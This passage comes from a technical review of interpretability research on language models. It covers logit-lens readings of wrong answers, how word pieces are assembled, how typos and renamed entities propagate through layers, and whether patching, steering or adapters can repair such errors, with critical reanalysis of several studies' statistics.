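The retrained rows help only when the software forbids every token except the digits. Otherwise other tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, outscore them. The adapters work in free writing, and Garcia recommends them as the practical fix. (The 83.1 per cent comes from adapters trained on a mixture of counting and addition; with counting alone, accuracy was 94.5 to 97.0 per cent.)

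I doubt that the count's direction itself causes the errors. On a set of more natural passages, its cosine with the digit rows was just as small, 0.015, yet Qwen3-8B chose the right digit in 88.7 per cent of cases. Garcia takes the small cosine as a sign that the problem extends to natural text. But if the model mostly counts correctly with the same misalignment, the misalignment can't be enough to explain its errors. A working model presumably converts the count into a digit in its later layers, and that conversion may fail on the harder prompts. The adapters left the count's direction at layer 2 as far from the digit rows as before, but the right digit's median rank at the last layer improved from about 56,000th to first, which is consistent with this view.

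### A suppression that fails

The errors in *Semantic Gravity Wells* reverse the usual pattern. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word each, but was told not to use the most natural word. For "The capital of France is", the forbidden word is "Paris". No single answer is right, and to obey, the model has to overwrite the word it would normally write. The figures below come from a corrected version of the paper, since the first version normalised the last layer twice.

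The more strongly the model originally preferred the forbidden word, the more often it broke the rule. It wrote the word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20 per cent, and in 44 per cent when that probability was at least 80 per cent. Within this second group, the forbidden word's final probability without the instruction was 94 per cent on prompts where the model later failed and 93 per cent on those where it obeyed. With the instruction, the probabilities were 86 and 22 per cent respectively. The lens readings for the two sets of prompts separated only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 (numbered from 0).

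The final layer's MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Most of the difference therefore comes from the MLP. However, these figures cover only the forbidden word, and the MLP may have raised the logits of rival tokens too.

In the causal test, the residual stream at the answer position was copied from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Before layer 18 this had no effect. In successes, it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 7 percentage points up to layer 25, by 24 points at layer 26 and by 38 at layer 27. The effect at layer 27 is uninformative, because no layer follows it and the patch just substitutes the other run's output. The small effects up to layer 25 suggest that the last two layers can restore most of the suppression by reading the instruction again from earlier positions.

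In failures, the same patch *lowered* the forbidden word's probability by up to 15 points, so the instruction must have raised it. This result partly reflects the sample used for patching, which contained equal numbers of failures from every level of preference. The instruction tends to raise the word's probability when the original preference is weak, and such failures are rare in the full set. Overall, the instruction raised the probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. In another 40 per cent of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not by enough.

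The paper also shows why successes need checking as well as failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but it did the same in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures.

### Wrong answers about facts

Ruscio and Thompson asked whether the right answer to a factual question is readable inside a model that answers wrongly. Their main experiments used eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the first token of the right answer with up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. They called a failure "readable" if the right answer's token scored higher than these in the middle layers (40 to 90 per cent of the way through the model).

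By this test, the logit lens found the right answer in 23 to 42 per cent of failures, a lens with a trained correction in 33 to 43 per cent, and a trained probe in 27 to 31 per cent. The control probe, trained on random labels, found it in 10 to 15 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among nine answers. The trained probe beat its control in every model, by 14 to 21 percentage points, so some failures contain usable evidence of the right answer.

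However, the right answer can be "readable" without being the model's leading candidate. It only has to beat the eight comparison answers, which don't have to include the wrong word the model finally writes. Some of these failures may be cases of late overwriting, but the test can't show how many.

The evidence for the right word seems to be present at the output but too weak. Raising the final vector's component along the right token's unembedding row to the level typical of successful answers put that token first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. Lowering the wrong token's component to its typical level worked in only 3 to 8 per cent. This doesn't identify the original cause, because the first edit pushes directly towards an answer the experimenter already knows. Even with that edit, the whole answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent of these cases.

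In all eight models, failures that were readable under the logit lens were 7 to 16 points harder to repair than unreadable ones with a similar margin, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Readable failures should have been easier to repair if late layers had merely displaced a right answer.

A general preference for common words explains few of these failures. The average final vector favoured the wrong token in 67 to 82 per cent of failures, and it tended to favour frequent tokens. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2 to 5 per cent of the failures.

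Ruscio and Thompson also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying the MLP outputs in the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing run corrected the first token in 50 to 90 per cent of cases. Copying them from a run on a different question corrected at most 10 per cent. Copying a larger set of components from the middle of the model, equal in number to all the attention and MLP sublayers in the last quarter, corrected 39 to 74 per cent. The failing runs had therefore often started to go wrong before the late layers.

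### Errors that never show the right word

Late overwriting probably accounts for only a minority of errors in ordinary text. *Darkness Visible* used a tuned lens to read a 12-layer model's predictions at each layer. The correct token ranked first at the end for 39 per cent of tokens, ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the end for 8 per cent, and never ranked first for 53 per cent. So the correct token had ranked first at some layer in about 13 per cent of the model's errors.

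Even the 13 per cent is probably an overestimate of late overwriting. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first for 3.5 per cent of tokens before any layer had run, and some of those must have been right by chance. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens mostly shows very common tokens in early layers. If a lens shows "the" everywhere, it will sometimes be right by chance, and the model will then seem to have overwritten the right word. However, much ordinary text is unpredictable, so these errors include many that no model could have avoided. The proportion may differ for questions with a definite answer.

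The right answer was unreadable under the logit lens in 58 to 77 per cent of the factual failures. An unreadable answer may still be present in some form, since in Qwen3-8B the probe succeeded while the lens mostly failed.

### Does the lens create the pattern?

A biased lens can show the right word even when the model never favoured it, as may have happened with "dog". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also found that the logit lens, unlike the tuned lens, mostly shows rare tokens in early layers.

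In the middle layers, though, the logit lens seems more likely to miss an answer than to produce a false one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a middle-layer vector into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two agreed 75.6 per cent of the time at middle layers. In nearly all the other steps, only Patchscopes found the right answer. This is some evidence that the lens rarely gives false alarms because it is reliable, though a lens that hardly ever found the right answer would also give few.

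If a study looks only at a model's failures, the right word can seem to form in the middle layers and then get lost, whichever lens is used. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the lens readings at the middle layers are random. When the model's final answer is wrong, the middle readings are still right half the time. Average accuracy on these failures therefore falls from 50 per cent in the middle layers to 0 at the end, even though no layer displaced a right answer.

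Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, with right answers from 1 to 3. Accuracy was close to one third, which is what guessing would give. When a model answered wrongly, they subtracted the probability of the right number from the probability of the number it wrote. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 21 percentage points over the last two layers, which they interpret as suppression of the right answer. But when the answer is wrong, the gap is always positive at the last layer, and it is close to zero at any layer where neither number has much probability. It would therefore grow late even if the right number had never been the more probable of the two.

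Their other evidence for suppression is modest. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching in the clean state of one attention head in the last layer reduced the right answer's lead by 10 to 15 per cent of the lost margin. Probes also recovered the count less well at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word, so some of the information was lost before reaching the position where the model answers. Datta and colleagues found similar results in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

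Comparing failed runs with successful ones guards against this selection effect, and using a second lens tests whether a result depends on the first. The 2023 result on false examples passes both checks. Accuracy kept rising with depth when the examples were correct, and Belrose and colleagues also saw the late decline with the tuned lens. Removing the copying heads and patching Pythia-1B's attention also changed the model's actual output, which is measured without a lens. These interventions show that the later layers help produce the wrong label, but they can't show that the right label was ahead before those layers ran, because a patch can supply an answer that the failing run never formed.

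## When a word in the prompt is changed, why is the damage sometimes confined and sometimes spread out?

Changing a word at first affects only the vectors at that word's tokens, and attention then carries the difference to later positions. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how the first layers process the new tokens, and they process a misspelling differently from a new name.

### How early layers put a word together

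Llama-2-7B's tokeniser cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model has to work out the word from these pieces, a process called *detokenisation*. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a sign of this in the first layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify, from the vector at a token's position, that token and the ones just before it. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in these layers at the last token of a word or name made of several tokens, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole.

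"Erasure" may be too strong a word. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran similar probes on newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. A token's identity was hardest to read around the middle of the model and became partly readable again later. Earlier positions have no access to the token, so the middle layers probably kept its identity in a form that linear probes read poorly. However, these probes covered all tokens, not just the last tokens of words.

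Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, compared correctly spelled and misspelled words. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary lay closest to the last piece's vector. Around layer 15 of 32, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the model recovered the original word in only about 40 per cent of cases.

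Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the mechanism by patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They first measured how close a split word's vector comes, near the end of Llama-2-7B, to the vector of the same word as a single token. "Po" plus "or" comes close to "poor" (cosine 0.91), but "err" plus "or" stays far from "error" (0.48). Both splits end in the same token, so the difference must come from what attention carries over from the first piece. Over thousands of such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the successful word into the failed one moved the result 53 per cent of the way to the successful word, compared with 8 per cent when the output came from an unrelated word.

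In pairs that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying this attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention therefore brings over the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Most of this process took between one and ten layers across the twelve models studied.

When the model fails to assemble a word from its pieces, it can read the last piece as the start of another word. After "advance" plus "d", Llama-2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter could only test words that also exist as a single token, so it is uncertain whether the model assembles rare words and names, which the tokeniser always splits, in the same way.

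### A misspelling and a new name

When an experimenter replaces one common name with another, the early layers identify the new name as usual, and the later layers solve the same problem with a different name. A misspelling often splits a familiar token into several pieces that rarely appeared together in training. If the early layers still recover the intended word, the later layers receive nearly the same information as before, and the damage stays confined. Otherwise, the error affects every later layer that uses the word. An uncommon name may also take several tokens, so the distinction between name swaps and misspellings is not absolute.

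A misspelling changes both the letters of a word and the way the tokeniser splits it. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). One version misspelled "young" as "youneg", which becomes two tokens. Another kept the correct spelling but split it into "y" and "oung". The researchers then looked for neurons that were more active on the misspelling than on the correct spelling, whether split or intact.

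Every model had many such neurons in its middle layers and other concentrations near the beginning or the end, so no single stage seems to handle misspellings alone. The neurons aren't specific to misspellings either, since switching off the top 0.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy from 86 to 73 per cent on misspelled definitions and from 100 to 84 per cent on correct ones.

### Six kinds of change compared

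*How Perturbations Propagate* damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and gave them to four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2. "Changed output" is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and damaged texts, from 0 (identical) to 1. "Loss" is the average negative log-probability per token, which was 3.92 on clean text.

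| What the experimenters changed | Changed output, 5% rate | Changed output, 30% rate | Loss, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, at random | 0.54 | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Characters, to a neighbouring key | 0.51 | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Tokens, at random | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Words, at random | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Words, to a synonym | 0.13 | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Order of tokens within one stretch | 0.11 | 0.39 | 6.02 |

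A 5 per cent error rate affects more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to tokens, which makes misspellings appear to do by far the most damage to the output. If each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The 0.54 for characters at the 5 per cent rate is therefore better compared with the 0.58 for tokens at the 30 per cent rate. On this rough comparison, misspelling a word changes the output about as much as replacing it with a random token.

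Synonyms did less damage than random words, though words without a synonym presumably stayed unchanged. The choice of replacement also matters when the position stays the same. The researchers compared HotFlip, an attack that searches for replacements that raise the loss, with random replacements at the same positions. At the 30 per cent rate, the loss in the smallest GPT-2 was 11.0 with HotFlip and 8.5 with random tokens, and HotFlip did more damage in all six models.

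Neither model family was more robust in general. At the 30 per cent rate, random tokens raised the loss less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, by 0.86, but shuffling raised it more, by 0.30. The families use different tokenisers, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

The study patched individual attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, but only for random tokens and shuffling, because the other changes can alter the number of tokens. Restoring a head's clean output tended to undo more of the damage if it was a copying head, which raises the score of whatever token it attends to. After controlling for layer and weight size, the rank correlation between copying and recovery of the loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. Copying heads may therefore help spread the damage, although the correlation could also arise because these heads have more influence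 in general.

### Fragile Reasoning: the same change in three models

Han and colleagues' *Fragile Reasoning* makes the strongest claim that damage is confined in some models and spread out in others. Of its 677 pairs of problems, 341 differ in the characters' names and 336 in how numbers are written. The table shows the main results for the instruction-tuned versions of the three models. A failure is a problem that the model solves only in its original form.

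| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Failures, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Failures, reworded numbers | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Mean first divergence layer, failures | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Mean first divergence layer, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Failures corrected by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
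| Most failures corrected by a repair | 16 of 305 | 27 of 222 | 14 of 195 |
| Class | Distributed | Localised | Entangled |

For the patching test, Han and colleagues took each model's first 60 failures and replaced the vectors at the differing token positions with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. They also set one attention or MLP sublayer to zero and checked whether the answer became correct.

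These recovery rates determine the class by the criteria given earlier. The class is localised if patching corrects more than half of the failures. If patching corrects less than a tenth, the class is distributed or entangled, depending on whether removing attention or removing MLPs corrects more.

Han and colleagues propose that the classes differ in how the difference travels through the model: in Llama it passes through a narrow bottleneck where a patch can stop it, while in Mistral and Qwen it takes several redundant routes, so stopping one isn't enough. This is plausible, and self-repair, described earlier, shows that models can have such redundancy. But the experiments don't rule out simpler explanations.

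### Are the failure rates plausible?

Mistral's failure rate of 63.1 per cent on reworded numbers is surprisingly high. A failure counts only if the model answered the original problem correctly, so it must have solved at least 63.1 per cent of those originals. Han and colleagues used version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports lower accuracies for the neighbouring versions on the full test set from which Han and colleagues took their problems: 39.7 per cent for version 0.1 and 56.2 per cent for version 0.3.

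The prompts and the selection of problems differ, so 63.1 per cent is not impossible. But unless version 0.2 did far better than its neighbours, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" must have made it fail nearly every problem it had solved before. A scoring fault could produce such a result, for instance if the rewording led the model to answer "18 dollars" and the scoring program accepted only "18". Accuracy on the original problems would help to settle this, but Han and colleagues don't report it.

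The failure count also ignores problems that go from wrong to right. A model that often switches between a right and a wrong answer will show many failures even if the change does no harm on average. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) measured the net change instead, testing 20 open models on 100 original problems and 5,000 variants with new names and numbers. Accuracy changed significantly in only eight models, including Llama-3-8B and version 0.1 of the instruction-tuned Mistral, but those two models' changes weren't significant under any of four other prompt formats.

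### Does early divergence predict failure?

In all three models, the readings of the two prompts diverged earlier on average when the model failed. The Cascading Amplification Index (CAI), the share of later steps at which the divergence grows, was also higher for failures: 0.62 against 0.55 in Mistral, 0.55 against 0.51 in Llama, and 0.50 against 0.47 in Qwen. These differences are statistically significant but too small to predict individual failures well.

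The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that did not fail, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Han and colleagues' best AUC is 0.679.

Knowing only the *kind* of change predicts failures just as well. According to the published failure rates, reworded numbers make up 70 per cent of Mistral's failures but only 33 per cent of its other pairs. A rule that ranks every reworded number above every new name therefore has an AUC of

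0.5 + (0.70 − 0.33) / 2 = 0.68.

The same calculation for the other models gives the last row of this table.

| AUC of each predictor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| CAI | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| Kind of change alone | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The internal measures may therefore detect little more than whether a prompt contains a reworded number. Comparing failures with other pairs within each kind of change would test this.

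Han and colleagues also describe a cascade in Mistral. At layer 4, the average divergence is about 1.7 times as large in failures as in stable pairs, and at the last layer it is 9.9 times as large. As in the letter-counting study described earlier, part of this growth comes from selecting failures, because two runs with different answers must differ at the last layer.

### Does zero recovery mean that the damage is spread out?

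Patching single layers corrected none of Qwen's 60 failures. This could be because the errors are spread across layers, or because the procedure put the wrong vectors in the wrong places.

Copying vectors by position is likely to misplace them when a number is reworded. In "$5" the currency comes before the number, and in "5 dollars" it comes after. Even if both versions have the same token count, copying by position puts the vector for the dollar sign where the number should be. If the token count changes, every later token shifts as well. The three models have different tokenisers, so the same rewording can shift positions in one model and not in another. This could explain some of the contrast between Llama and Qwen.

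New names should be easier to correct by patching. Han and colleagues' average ablation results for each kind of change imply that about 15 of Qwen's 60 failures involved new names. When a new name has as many tokens as the old one, restoring the old name's vectors at the first layer should reproduce nearly the whole clean run. So a working patch should have corrected at least some of these failures, unless almost all the new names changed the number of tokens.

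Patching at the input and patching every layer at once, the two checks described earlier, would have shown whether the procedure worked. Han and colleagues report neither check, although three of the five models that Labiosa and colleagues compared had failed the every-layer check.

The ablation results also fit poorly with the classes. Removing a single MLP sublayer corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, and removing a single attention sublayer corrected 24. In Mistral, the figures were 21 and 27. Either many of these errors are not distributed, or the removals corrected them by luck.

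There is a serious possibility that these corrections happen by chance. Qwen has 28 layers with two sublayers each, so each failed problem had 56 chances to be corrected, and it counted as corrected if removing any one sublayer produced the right answer. In Mistral, removing a given attention sublayer corrected an answer only about 3.5 per cent of the time. Running the same test on unchanged problems that the model gets wrong would show how often removing a sublayer corrects an answer by chance.

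Llama's results may have a similar explanation. On average, removing any one of about 11 of its 64 sublayers corrected a failed answer. This looks more like a near tie between the right and wrong answers, which many kinds of disturbance could reverse, than a single bottleneck. If patches with random values corrected nearly as many failures as the clean vectors did, Llama's 43 recoveries would be weak evidence of where its errors began.

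The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" is even less certain, because the counts for attention and MLPs differ by only six problems in Mistral and five in Qwen. With 60 problems per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Do the repairs support the classes?

Han and colleagues predicted that localised failures would be the easiest to repair. Their two main repair methods were *steering*, which adds the average difference between the original and changed problems to a layer's vector, and retraining a few layers chosen using the diagnosis. Both worked best on Llama. Steering corrected 12.2 per cent of its failures, compared with 7.2 per cent for Qwen and 5.2 per cent for Mistral. Retraining corrected 11.3, 7.2 and 4.9 per cent respectively.

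Steering corrected a larger share of Llama's failures than of Qwen's, but the gap is 5.0 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.9, so it could be chance. The gap between Llama and Mistral is clearer, at 6.9 points with a standard error of about 2.5. But Llama's errors being easier to correct doesn't show that they are localised, because nearly tied answers would also be easier to correct. Steering also left almost nine out of ten of Llama's failures uncorrected.

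A third method, ROME, directly edits an MLP's weights. Applied to Qwen, it gave a recovery of −2 out of 180 and mostly produced malformed text. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that entangled failures resist local edits, but an edit that breaks the model's output would fail on any kind of error. The number of failures corrected can't be negative, so the score must also count answers that the edit made worse, and it isn't directly comparable with the other repair rates.

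### What would show that an error is distributed?

An error counts as distributed only if single-layer interventions fail and a joint intervention that could also have failed succeeds. Copying the whole residual stream at every position doesn't qualify, because it always succeeds. A better test copies what individual sublayers add to the stream, first one at a time and then in groups.

Changing several parts of a model together can have a larger effect than their separate effects added together. Busigin and Pinter studied how Llama-2-7B assembles words from pieces, and found that patching one attention head in layer 1 closed 17 per cent of the gap between a failed and a successful word. Patching two other heads together closed 7 per cent, and patching all three closed 39 per cent. Redundancy can have a similar effect. In words of five pieces, damaging all the middle positions together did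 1.6 times as much harm as the sum of damaging each one separately, because the intact positions partly compensated when only one was damaged.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared single layers with blocks of layers on a different task. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal states whether a passage had probably been in its training data, then added random noise to those states. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise at layer 28 lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.001, while noise at layers 25 to 31 together lowered it by 0.021. They concluded that the information is spread across the block.

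The design is useful, but this comparison is unfair because the noise in the block was five times as strong. At equal strength, the loss from noise in the block was also only 0.001. The comparison in Mistral-7B is fairer because the noise was equally strong. The AUC rose by 0.003 with noise in layer 18 alone and fell by 0.025 with noise in layers 14 to 22. But the AUC varied by about 0.030 between subsets of the data, so this is weak evidence too. Noise in nine layers also does more damage overall than noise in one, so the test needs a control block of the same size at a similar depth.

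Yu and colleagues also found that patching only the last token had almost no effect, and they suggest that later layers recovered the information from other positions. This is another reason not to infer from a failed patch that an error is spread across layers, since the information may be in one layer but at several positions.

Adding noise to a block can show that it carries information, but not that restoring it would correct an error. The misleading-label experiment in *In-Context Fixation*, described earlier, comes closer to showing that. Patching five layers of Llama-3.2-1B together recovered most of the loss, but patching any single layer recovered little.

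The same test could be run on Qwen's mathematics failures, starting with replacement names that have the same number of tokens as the originals. Once the procedure has passed the input check, the next step is to patch single sublayers and then groups, with vectors from an unrelated problem as a control. The errors would count as distributed if patching no single layer restored the answer and patching a group restored it much more often than the control did.

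## Does knowing the layer show where to repair the error?

A lasting repair often works no better at the layer where patching corrects the error than at other layers, and sometimes works worse. Such a repair might involve retraining the layer or always adding a fixed vector to its output. Several studies have tested this by trying repairs at other layers as well.

In an early test, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts stored in GPT-J. The researchers added noise to the subject of each sentence, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP sublayers at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used ROME, the weight-editing method mentioned earlier, to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the edits' success. Adding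 the patching result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Patching results could predict little about an edit's success, because edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible effect at every layer tested except the last. The edits also replaced a true answer with a false one, which is the reverse of correcting an error. Hase and colleagues therefore tried a version closer to repair, in which the edit had to raise the right answer's probability while noise was still being added to the subject. In this version the patching results were related to success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from those results.

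### Damage that fades and damage that builds up

Labiosa and colleagues compared divergence, patching and repair on school mathematics problems that they had corrupted in six ways. Typos and scanning errors affected 5 per cent of characters, while spacing errors, swapped capitals and speech-like substitutions affected 10 per cent. Homophones replaced 20 per cent of words.

The cosine divergence between clean and changed runs followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, it was large in the first layers, and later layers partly reduced it. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. The recovery rates in the table are meant to measure how much of the initial divergence has disappeared by the last layer. For the last three models, the table leaves out homophones, which had recovery rates of 34.5 to 39.8 per cent.

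| Model | Pattern | Recovery rate | Failures corrected by the identity patch | Correlation of divergence with patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Absorbed | 34.5–60.0% | 100% | −0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Absorbed | 21.0–51.5% | 60% | +0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | Builds up | 0–3.5% | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | Builds up | 0–4.5% | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Builds up | 0–5.2% | 67% | +0.03 |

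The recovery rates may not match their definition. The rate should be negative if divergence grows beyond its initial value, but none of the published rates is negative. Every rate is also a multiple of 0.5 per cent, or 0.2 per cent for Qwen, as it would be if it were a count out of 200 problems, or 500 for Qwen. The rates may therefore be the share of problems in which divergence fell. If so, the two groups of models would still differ, but the table wouldn't show how much the later layers reduce divergence.

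A model can show more divergence than another without making more errors. With three other kinds of misspelling, Llama's divergence at the last layer was four to five times Phi's, yet Llama kept 87 to 90 per cent of its right answers, while Phi kept only 60 to 72 per cent.

The build-up was stronger in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5, the ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. It was 2.08 in Llama-3.2-1B and 5.29 in Llama-3-8B, though these two models differ in release as well as size. Within each family, the ratio rose with model size for all six kinds of corruption. No family changed from one pattern to the other, so we can't tell from these runs whether the pattern depends on something other than family.

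### Where a clean state helps

Patching worked best in early layers, at layers 1 to 8 in Phi and layer 1 in Llama, with some benefit in Llama up to layer 8. Only these two of the five models passed the 80 per cent threshold for the identity patch.

In both models, patching tended to work best at the layers where the states diverged least, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.72. But neighbouring layers are so similar that each model's layers amount to only 3 to 5 independent observations. Labiosa and colleagues discount Gemma's positive correlation because the model failed the threshold, but Mistral failed it too, so its correlation of −0.75 should also be discounted.

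At least in Llama, the correlation may be negative only because divergence grows with depth while recovery falls. Two such trends correlate negatively whatever causes them. Recovery could fall with depth because the model writes out its working, and each new token draws on the prompt at every layer. If a patch replaces the prompt's states only after layer 25, the first 25 layers still use the corrupted prompt while the model writes. A patch after layer 2 leaves far less of the corruption in place. Early layers could therefore give the best recovery even if the wrong step in the working arose in a much later layer.

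The divergence of failed problems could also be distinguished from that of other problems only in later layers. In Phi, the difference developed at layers 20 to 27 and was largest from layer 28 onwards, well after the layers where patching helped.

### Where an adapter helps

Labiosa and colleagues placed their adapters in the attention sublayers of four or five neighbouring layers and trained them to give the clean answers to corrupted problems. The table gives the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, compared with the same model without an adapter, averaged over three training runs.

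| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The deepest adapters did the least harm in all three models but brought almost no benefit. Adapting every layer was worse than adapting any single window in the table, and it lowered accuracy on uncorrupted problems by 8 to 14 points.

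The results of Labiosa and colleagues show that the layers flagged by diagnostics can be bad places for an adapter, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that these layers are the worst places. In Phi, patching pointed to layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered performance by about 1 point, but adapters at layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 5.3. In Llama, layers 5 to 9 were the worst in the table, but when the researchers later trained new adapters and included layers 10 to 14, adapters in that window lowered performance by 12.2 points. In Qwen, the worst window was the one that two statistics of the model's weights and gradients predicted would be best.

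Divergence was sometimes a reasonable guide to where to put an adapter. In Llama and Qwen, it was greatest in the deepest layers, where adapters did the least harm.

The results for the other two models are inconclusive. In Gemma, no window changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points. In Mistral, every window lowered accuracy, by up to 19.4 points, but when the researchers repeated one case with a learning rate five times lower, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The original rate may also have been too high for the middle layers of the other models. If so, the table partly shows which layers tolerate a high learning rate.

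### A gain that came from cutting answers short

An earlier version of the experiment showed large benefits. In Phi, adapters at layers 15 to 19 seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. Their training included an extra term meant to keep the model's internal states stable.

The test had stopped every answer after 100 tokens, and many answers hadn't reached the final number by then. The scoring program treated these unfinished answers as empty, which favoured any adapter that made the model write shorter solutions. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapters lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. For a set of adapters at Qwen's layers 24 to 27, the apparent gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 7.5.

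Newly trained adapters in the same Qwen window gave the +0.3 in the table. The results of two training procedures at one location therefore differed by almost 8 points, about as much as the results at the best and worst locations in Qwen.

### Why would an early repair do harm?

Labiosa and colleagues propose that an early adapter disturbs all the layers after it, including computations that were working, and call this *cascade disruption*. To measure it, they ran each model on uncorrupted problems, both with and without the adapters, and compared the states. The states were identical before the adapted layers, diverged there and stayed apart through the last layer. The earliest adapters caused the most total disturbance. In all four models measured, windows with more disturbance tended to have lower accuracy (rank correlations of −0.43 to −0.66), but with six windows per model, none of these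 correlations is statistically significant.

Answer length may matter too. A model that writes out its working builds on its own earlier tokens, so a small disturbance has many chances to cause a mistake. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with short answers, adapters had close to zero effect in most windows of Phi and Qwen. The clearest exception was Phi's layers 10 to 14, where adapters lowered the score by 1.8 points.

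Cascade disruption can't be the whole explanation. The total sums the disturbance over all later layers, so it includes more layers for early adapters. If the disturbance alone determined the harm, layers 0 to 4 would be the worst place for adapters in every model. In Qwen, adapters there reduced performance by 0.6 points, compared with 7.8 at layers 8 to 11. Perhaps the earliest adapters also help with some misspellings, since the first layers assemble words from their pieces, and this help offsets part of the harm.

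### Restoring a state and learning a correction

A patch inserts the exact state the model had on the clean version of the same problem. This requires the clean prompt, which is not available when someone uses the model, and affects only that one run. A repair must work from the corrupted prompt alone, and it stays in place for every input, including those the model already handles correctly.

In a toy example with two-component vectors, one typo shifts a layer's state by (2, 0) and another shifts it by (0, 2). Patching removes each shift exactly. Steering applies one fixed correction, which here subtracts the average shift of (1, 1) from every state. This leaves an error of (1, −1) for the first typo, (−1, 1) for the second, and (−1, −1) for an uncorrupted prompt. Steering therefore reduces the length of each typo's error from 2 to about 1.4, but it also adds an error of length 1.4 to a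 prompt that had none.

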